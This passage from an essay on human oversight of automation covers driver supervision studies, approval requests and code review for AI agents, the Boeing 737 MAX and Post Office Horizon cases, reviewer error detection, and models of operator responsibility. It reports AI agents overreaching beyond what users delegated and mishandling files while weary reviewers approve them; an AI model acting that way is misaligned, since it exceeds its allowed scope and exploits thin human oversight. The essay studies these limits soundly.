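The drivers knew they were in a study, with staff in the car and no other traffic. Some said it probably wouldn't have been dangerous to hit the target, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. On a public road, drivers might have grabbed the wheel sooner. The study also had no group driving by hand, so we can't know from it how many people would have hit the bag without automation.

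The driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares manual driving with Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers made their first manoeuvre significantly later when supervising than when driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. Most of them dealt with hazards proactively in manual driving. The time drivers took to first look at a hazard differed for only one of the hazards, and the researchers suspected that this difference was due to chance. These findings fit the Volvo result, in which the delay came after the driver had seen the danger.

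Looking away from the road still makes a failure harder to handle. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning drivers to take over. Each driver made two drives. In one they read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes up. In the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure, drivers took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane more often if they had been doing the search task. Their eyes also moved erratically, presumably because they were checking the road to see what was happening and the dashboard to see whether the automation was still on.

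Researchers have found similar effects outside driving. Victor and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis that pooled 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. It found that more automation improved routine performance, but operators knew less about what was going on and had more trouble recovering when the automation failed.

A supervised machine may still be safer than an unassisted person. Every driver at the test track faced a failure within half an hour, but a real driver might go years without one. Meanwhile, the system might prevent crashes the driver would have caused. Experiments that stage a failure for everybody measure how good a safeguard the supervisor is when the machine fails, but not whether supervised machines are safer overall.

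### When checking takes longer than doing

Some supervision is possible but takes up the time that the machine was supposed to save. Ijtsma found in 2019 that adding robots to work outside a spacecraft could take more of the astronauts' time than if they did the robots' tasks themselves, because of the interactions needed to monitor the results.

Supervising a robot can easily take more of a person's time than doing the task by hand. The supervisor may have to command the robot, wait, and confirm the result before the robot can start its next task. Suppose an astronaut could tighten a fitting in five minutes. If instructing the robot takes two minutes and confirming that the fitting is tight takes four, the astronaut spends an extra minute even when the robot makes no mistakes. The astronaut is free while the robot works, but only in short stretches. The robot doesn't reduce the workload,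 but it may still be worth having if it keeps a person out of danger.

A 1980 study by Ephrath, cited by Bainbridge, found a similar loss with decision aids. The whole system performed worse when a computer helped the operator, because the operator was making the decisions anyway and checking the computer added work.

The difficulty in supervising software is usually volume. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour of the agent's work would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the office would need four people to supervise one agent. One person could check only 180 of the 600 actions. If six actions were wrong, a person who chose which to check at random and recognized every mistake they saw would catch about two. To check every action, they could spend no more than six seconds on each.

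The calculation is pessimistic because it treats all actions alike. If 570 of the 600 only read files and could do no damage, checking the other 30 would take only ten minutes. But someone would first have to sort the harmless actions from the risky ones, and mistakes that get through are likely to be in actions that look harmless.

Several agents working together produce more output for a supervisor to check, and they pass work to one another while the supervisor is still reading. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists ways such systems can fail, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

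### Approval requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, and wait for an answer. This gives the user as much time as they want to catch a harmful action before it happens.

The user has to read a long series of the agent's requests, most of them harmless, and spot the rare bad one. Bainbridge said people fail at a similar kind of watching. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) puts the number at hundreds per session. At 20 seconds each, 300 requests would take 100 minutes to check properly, and the user probably turned to the agent to save time.

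Users can respond by approving everything quickly or turning the requests off. The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a setting that let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports only cover cases that went wrong, they can't show how often people use the setting without trouble. They do show why a log of permissions is weak evidence that somebody was supervising.

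Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed another 115. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the seriousness of the possible consequences and the time they had. The researchers warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Proposed tools that learn from a user's past decisions when to ask again could therefore ask less often because a tired user kept approving requests.

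In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The experiment recorded their decisions, whereas interviews and surveys record what people say they do. Some of the agent's actions overreached, meaning they went beyond what the user had delegated. Some participants approved actions one at a time, others relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

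The participants may have approved requests without reading them, but they may also have read a request and misjudged it or thought it reasonable. Approval requests are a poor safeguard, but the experiment gives some support for using them, because approving each action blocked more overreach than the obvious alternative, rules that people wrote in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person answering these requests is usually also trying to get their own work done. Monitoring an autopilot is part of a pilot's job, but a programmer has a feature to finish, and every request interrupts that work.

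### Reviewing code that agents write

Companies can also let the agent work alone and have a person review the result. Programmers already reviewed one another's work this way. An engineer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the main codebase.

Amazon has reportedly made this stricter for AI-assisted work. Junior and mid-level engineers there need a more senior engineer to sign off such changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. Such a rule settles who must approve a change, but it doesn't give that person more time. Suppose a senior engineer reviews four changes a day from each of five juniors and spends 15 minutes on each change. The reviews take five hours a day, and if AI doubles the juniors' output, they take ten.

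*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm came close to the target in the tenth month, and by then its own labels attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

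| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number without human review rose from 11 to roughly 99, or about ninefold, if the figures for volume and review share a starting point.

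The median reviewer also left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of the extra pull requests carefully and found nothing wrong, but they would have had to read much faster than before to do that for all of them.

None of this obviously lowered quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work (reverts) fell slightly. After an AI-authored change went in, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. When He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. So reviewers weren't approving AI code with less scrutiny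 than other code, but they had too much of both to review.

This is the best evidence against the gloomier predictions about oversight, and it suggests much of the lost review may have caught few problems. But reverts miss code that works today but will be hard to change next year, and security holes that nobody has found. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-authored. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but leave open whether it declined slowly.

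Software teams also have an unusual amount of time to correct mistakes before they cause harm. They can often undo a bad change in minutes, and many faults do no harm until someone uses the feature. Thin supervision is therefore less dangerous than it would be in a car. The finding is little reassurance about an agent that sends payments or deletes files that have no backup.

The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed data from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traceable AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than a general habit of neglecting AI code. Human comments per thousand lines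 also declined, a possible sign, according to the paper, that reviewers are paying less attention.

At He and colleagues' company, AI tools took over much of the reviewing that people no longer did. That is a sensible response to having more code than people could review, but it recreates Bainbridge's problem with alarms, because someone now has to notice when the automated reviewer misses something. The engineer who approves a change would have to supervise both the agent that wrote the code and the tool that checked it.

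## What an operator can know about an opaque machine's action

Extra time does not help a reviewer who cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Opacity is an operator's inability to tell what a machine is doing, why, or what it will do next. It takes three forms, which interfere with different parts of an accountable person's job:

- Nobody has told the operator that a function exists. The operator cannot watch for it, practise for its failure or recognise it when it acts.
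- The operator sees an output but cannot inspect how the machine produced it. This stops the operator from finding the faulty step, repairing it, or proving to anyone else that the output is wrong.
- The operator can inspect everything the machine has done but cannot predict what it will do next. The operator may be able to explain a failure afterwards, but cannot decide beforehand when it is safe to leave the machine alone.

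A coding agent can be unpredictable in this way even if it keeps a complete log. Suppose it tidies a folder correctly on Monday and the user reads every command it ran. The user still can't tell from the log whether the agent will delete something important from a slightly different folder on Tuesday, so they have to watch it again or limit what it can delete.

Opacity does little harm in an engine computer, which pilots do not have to check. It becomes a problem when an organisation relies on the operator to catch a failure, or holds the operator responsible for one.

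### A function missing from the manual

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered airline service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules required the column to get heavier. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

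In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if two kinds of measurement showed that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped one of the two measurements and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After that, a single faulty sensor for the angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) could activate it. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

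In its 2020 report, the US House transportation committee traced how MCAS came to be left out of pilots' manuals. Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that presenting it as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but its training specialists did not know about the stronger version of MCAS.

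In October 2018, engineers fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their written report did not mention cutting the power.

The following morning, 29 October, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

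Boeing assumed pilots would treat any unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a failure with a memorised procedure, and would respond within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots therefore never had to recognise the movement amid the other alarms that the fault would set off.

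Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report. One was that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. Others were the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete report from the previous flight, and how the final crew managed the emergency and communicated with each other.

The crew that landed safely the night before the Lion Air crash did not know about MCAS either, which counts against blaming the manual alone. After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and referred pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure without naming MCAS, but this added information did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor but could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel at such high speed. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the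 nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

Knowing about MCAS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a pilot to survive its failure. Leaving it out of the manual still took away crews' chance to practise, and it made a failure they could have learned to recognise look like several unrelated ones. A manufacturer can reasonably leave a function out of the manual if pilots never have to counter it, but Boeing was relying on pilots to counter MCAS if it failed.

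### Shortfalls that subpostmasters could not examine

Subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. From September 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in all its branches. Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If Horizon showed £42,000 and the subpostmaster found £40,000, the branch had a shortfall of £2,000.

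When Horizon showed a shortfall, a clerk might have given the wrong change, someone might have stolen money, or Horizon's figure might have been wrong. Subpostmasters could recount the cash and question their staff, but to check Horizon itself, they needed technical records that Fujitsu held.

The High Court described one such error in 2019. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen froze while a user was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. The user pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, although nobody had lost any money.

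The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was introduced that it could show losses that did not exist. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data "was always accurate". It held subpostmasters liable under their contracts for the apparent losses, and in England and Wales it used Horizon's figures to prosecute some of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

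Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted as a result, and many thousands were held responsible for losses that never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reported that about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress and expected the number to rise. Some had faced demands for tens or hundreds of pounds, while others had gone to prison or become bankrupt.

Subpostmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived, so many of them had suspected the right cause, but they couldn't prove it. They could accept Horizon's figure and make up the shortfall, or reject it without being able to show where the error was. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which had far better access to the evidence, insisted that the figures were right.

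The inquiry's first volume states its conclusion about what employees knew but leaves the supporting evidence for later volumes. Its chair said in July that he was "still some months away" from finishing the other five volumes, which he will publish together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intends to criticise, who can respond before publication. The inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability. The police are considering criminal charges separately, and Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they had interviewed 12 suspects under caution.

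The public has paid for most of the redress. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Fujitsu accepted that it had a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything.

### The presumption that the computer was working

English criminal law made Horizon's opacity a bigger problem for defendants. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party that relied on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it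 was not.

According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly to rebut the presumption. The prosecution must then prove that it was. This is fair when a defendant can get the system's fault records, but a subpostmaster already needed evidence about Horizon to make the Post Office produce its own.

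Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the Post Office argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission. After the law changed, Post Office prosecutors no longer had to prove in court that Horizon was reliable.

There are practical reasons not to bring the old rule back. The UK government noted that section 69 would now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, which appear in a great many prosecutions. It proposed changing the current rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and not for evidence that a device merely records. That line is hard to draw, because breathalysers, whose readouts the government counted as "recorded", also use software to turn a sensor's signal into a number.

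Probable Futures, a research group that responded to the consultation, wants the prosecution and the developers to bear the burden of proving that the software is reliable. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, also considered the presumption increasingly unsuitable, but the Horizon trial judge warned that there was no simple replacement.

The consultation closed in April 2025, and by September 2026 the government had not published its outcome. After an attempt in the House of Lords to amend the rule, a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

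### Finding the few wrong outputs

The Post Office treated every shortfall as real, but most organisations that ask people to check a machine's work admit that some of it will be wrong. The reviewer has to find the errors among the correct outputs. Woods suggested modelling this task as signal detection, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them.

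Suppose each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs generally look more suspicious than good ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are. The threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer flags it. Penalties for accepting or overriding the machine can move the threshold, but they don't make the reviewer better at recognising errors.

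If a machine produces 10,000 outputs and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good outputs will catch nine errors, miss one, and raise about 200 false alarms. Only nine of the roughly 209 flags, or about 4 percent, are correct.

This reviewer is very good. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and wrong outputs, the usual measure of sensitivity is

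*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good outputs flagged),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Here *d′* is 1.28 − (−2.05), or about 3.3, so the average wrong output looks 3.3 standard deviations more suspicious than the average good one. The table shows what the same reviewer would achieve with other thresholds.

| Good outputs wrongly flagged | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
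|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 999 | 1% |
| 2% | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 10 | 37% |

A manager tired of false alarms may push the reviewer towards the bottom row, where four of the ten errors get through. If one of those errors causes harm, investigators will focus on the output the reviewer passed and may never consider the 190 false alarms the manager avoided.

Most of the difficulty arises because errors are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the original reviewer would catch 900 and raise 180 false alarms, so 83 percent of the flags would be real. Improving the machine therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. The machine may still be well worth improving, since fewer errors would reach anyone.

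Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The 90 percent in the example therefore applies only to a particular reviewer working with a particular machine. An experienced accountant might spot a misplaced decimal point at once but miss a forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

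Woods wondered whether people could filter a machine's outputs by noticing when an answer looked odd for its type of problem, or by remembering the situations in which the machine usually failed. Both depend on experience, and the second stops working when the machine's behaviour changes. A program's confidence scores may not help much. Woods warned that the scores of the time often only ranked the answers, but used a scale that suggested the gaps between scores were meaningful, so a diagnosis with a score of 80 was not necessarily twice as likely as one with a score of 40.

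### Checking the outcome or checking the work

Pritchett distinguishes monitoring only the outcomes of another agent's work from monitoring both the outcomes and what went into the work.

To check an outcome, a person needs enough experience of the work to sense whether the result is correct and suits the situation. A bookkeeper who knows a supplier will notice a £40,000 payment for an order that normally costs £4,000. The bookkeeper can make this check quickly, without knowing how the payment software works.

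Checking the inputs and the reasoning takes much more knowledge than checking the outcome. The bookkeeper must confirm that the invoice is genuine, that the software read it properly and calculated the right amount, and that the bank carried out the instruction. Pritchett describes this as a parallel process, and it can come close to doing the job again. But it can catch a forged invoice for an ordinary £4,000, which an outcome check would miss.

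The person also needs the right information at the right time. Pritchett describes research on checking whether a small electric aircraft has enough charge for its next flight. Someone who sees only the battery level does not know how much energy the flight will need, which depends on the payload, the wind, and the battery's temperature and condition. They may raise a false alarm if they check while the aircraft is still charging, or delay the take-off if they wait until charging ends. Even a careful person with access to a shared database therefore cannot detect every problem.

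An independent source of information protects against errors in the machine's data. Subpostmasters could count the cash to check how much money they had, but not how much they should have had. The MAX had a second angle-of-attack sensor, which could have exposed the faulty one, but MCAS used only one sensor at a time. A warning that the sensors' readings differed did not work on most of the fleet because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

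### Whether explanations help

Explanations could help people check a machine's reasoning, but Woods found in 1985 that developers had commercial reasons not to provide them. Some feared that revealing the chains of rules behind their programs' answers would help competitors. Others feared that a user who learned too much from good explanations could leave the company and compete with it. More recently, Pritchett complained that developers can call a system "explainable" if it describes its reasoning in the machine's own terms, which may not show the operator how the system could fail in the current situation.

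An explanation can also make an output more persuasive without making errors easier to see. The reviewer then accepts more good outputs and more bad ones. In signal-detection terms, the explanation lowers the reviewer's threshold for accepting an output but doesn't change sensitivity, the ability to tell good outputs from bad. An experiment can detect this only if it includes cases in which the AI is wrong.

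Jabbour and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, while others had a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were coloured patches on the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI, and their accuracy changed as follows with it.

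| AI model | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. The researchers calculated a 2.3-point improvement (the rounded figures give 2.2), which could have been due to chance. The patches sometimes fell on parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians, but most did not use the warning.

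More recent results with clinicians are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists examine images of skin lesions. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI gave reasons in terms dermatologists use than when it gave only its diagnosis. The benefit is modest, and each dermatologist saw only 16 images.

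In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues found less benefit from explanations. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but that further change could have been chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. Ten participants are too few to show who is likely to benefit, but the results do show that explanations can mislead some people even when the average error falls.

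In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people without medical training answer factual questions with the help of an AI model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, as one would expect if the explanations had lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

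The experiment suggests that explanations are more useful when they give the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who opens and understands a source can compare the answer with evidence from outside the model. Even someone who knows little about the subject can see a contradiction. But when the explanation of a wrong answer is fluent, consistent and cites no source, the reviewer may need to know the right answer already to see what is wrong with the explanation.

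## The operator's share of an outcome and the blame operators receive

An operator who can't tell whether a machine's answer is right may only sign off on it. Before anyone blames or excuses that operator, they need some idea of how much the operator affected the outcome, which is called the operator's causal responsibility. Engineers have tried to calculate it, and psychologists have measured how much of it other people attribute to operators.

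In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate the operator's share of an outcome. They treat the person and the machine as one system and work out how much of the variation in its actions comes from the person alone.

### Entropy and the operator's share

The ResQu model uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, because we already know the result. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time is in between, because we can guess heads and usually be right.

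If *X* is an action and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each action the person might take, the entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

For the 90 percent coin, this gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

Knowing one thing can reduce our uncertainty about another. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, once we know *Y*. Douer and Meyer define the person's share as

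Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the whole system's final action. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the measurements the machine collects, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The top line is the uncertainty about the final action that remains when we know everything the machine did. The model assumes that nothing else inside the system adds noise, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

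The formula is simpler when the machine only makes a recommendation, *Y*, and the person's choice, *X*, settles what happens:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the choice together. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's recommendation determines the person's choice, to 1, when the person's choices are unrelated to the recommendations.

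Suppose a program recommends paying half of all insurance claims and refusing the other half, and a clerk overrides 10 percent of each kind of recommendation. If we don't know what the program recommended, the clerk is equally likely to pay or refuse, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. If we do know, we can predict the clerk's choice 90 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, as with the biased coin, so the clerk's share is 0.47.

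Overriding one recommendation in ten gives the clerk nearly half of the responsibility because entropy rises steeply as soon as a person becomes slightly unpredictable.

| Recommendations the clerk departs from | Clerk's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the clerk always does the opposite of what the program recommends and still gets a share of zero, because we can predict every decision from the recommendation. The share measures how independent the clerk's decisions are of the program's recommendations, not how often the two disagree.

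### What the share leaves out

The formula doesn't distinguish good overrides from random ones. Suppose 10 percent of the program's recommendations are wrong, equally often in each direction. One clerk overrides exactly those, and so decides every claim correctly. Another rolls a ten-sided die for each claim and overrides the program whenever the die lands on one. Both clerks override the program equally often, so both have a share of 0.47. But the second clerk decides only 82 percent of claims correctly, compared with the 90 percent the program would get right alone.

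Random overriding does not affect Douer and Meyer's calculations, because they assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and tries to get the best result. But it would matter to a company that used the formula to check whether its reviewers were contributing anything, because the reviewers could raise their score by rejecting good work.

A low share can also reflect either careful review or none. A clerk who investigates every claim and finds the program right each time has a share of zero, and so does a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading the claim. If the program later makes a mistake and both clerks let it through, most people would want to treat them differently, but their shares give no reason to.

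Another difficulty is that the share is an average over many decisions, while people usually want to assign blame for one. Douer and Meyer discuss an existing model that scores single events. It gives a person a causal responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to what other people did, that would have made that person's action decisive. If a wrong payment needed the clerk's approval, the clerk could have stopped it, so *N* is 0 and the clerk's score is 1. If a colleague had also approved it and either approval was enough, *N* is 1 and the clerk's score is one-half.

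The clerk who accepts everything therefore has a share of 0 in the ResQu model and may have a score of 1 for a particular payment. The numbers don't conflict, because the clerk could have stopped that payment but makes no difference to how the office handles claims in general. Douer and Meyer chose the average to help designers, who have to plan for future accidents. They also hope it will expose cases in which people blame an operator who contributed little. The measure can show that a job was badly designed, but an investigator would still need to find out what the operator could have done on the day.

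### A person in the loop of a weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an automated weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. A person sees the classification, has some separate evidence, and then decides whether to engage. In their main example, 20 percent of the objects are targets, and the person and the weapon's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

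The person's share of the outcome depends mostly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets, which Douer and Meyer measure as sensitivity, or *d′*. The person's share falls below 20 percent if the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero if it is more than three times the person's. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor at it, since the person has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

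In all of these cases the person has the final say, but an official who insists on a "human in the loop" can still get one who almost never changes what the weapon does. Even a diligent person with much worse evidence than the machine's would rationally follow the machine, because doing so gets better results.

The share goes up again if the person and the designers disagree about the costs of mistakes. Douer and Meyer give a case in which the machine is three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share is under 10 percent when both require similar evidence before engaging, but rises to between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. Someone who thinks the designers care too little about hitting civilians will rely less on the machine's classification, even though the machine is better at recognising them.

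The model also gives the same share whether the weapon needs the person's authorisation to attack or attacks unless the person stops it. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the two arrangements differ less than people suppose, but the result depends on leaving out time. A person with two seconds to stop an attack may not manage it, while a person who has to authorise the attack can prevent it by doing nothing.

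### A false alert at a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) calculated the operator's share for a job and compared it with what colleagues thought. The operator worked in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a container runs out, a sensor triggers an alert, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk.

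An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes about 15 minutes and, if the alert was right, costs the factory an average of 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a container that still has milk in it costs an average of 5,040 shekels.

The alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty was right about 90 percent of the time. So after an alert, even if the operator thinks there is still milk, there is a 99.8 percent chance that the container is empty. Checking then has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, and flushing about 11. The operator should therefore flush after every alert. Since the alert then determines what the operator does, the operator's share of the outcome is zero.

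Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In the first, the shift supervisor filled a container and then left the control room. Half an hour later, an alert indicated that the container was empty, and the operator flushed it, destroying about 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer thought he was fully responsible, and the production worker held a similar view.

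In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, checked it, and found it was right. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay. Those three could hold an operator responsible for a loss whether he trusted the alert or checked it.

Douer and colleagues conclude that outsiders attribute too much responsibility to the operator. Their evidence is weak because it consists of five answers, which they acknowledge are only anecdotal. The question was also ambiguous. The managers rated whether the operator was "responsible", and they may have meant that dealing with alerts was his job, which would be true even if his causal share of the outcome was zero.

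The managers also had a reasonable point about the first incident, because a container lasts four hours on average and an alert half an hour after filling is suspicious. Losing a full container costs 10,000 shekels, so spending 750 shekels to check is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert is above about 7 percent. The supervisor said that the operator could have called him to ask, which would have cost almost nothing. The calculation allowed only for flushing the container or climbing the ladder, and used the average reliability of all alerts. If an operator can make a phone call and sometimes learn that an alert is false, obeying every alert is no longer the best policy, and the operator's share is no longer zero.

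### When operators feel responsible

The control-room operator at the dairy excused a colleague who had followed the alert. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when a machine narrows their choices. They analysed data from 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the participant watched a video from the drone, saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

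A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

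People with one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility among people with two, four or six actions.

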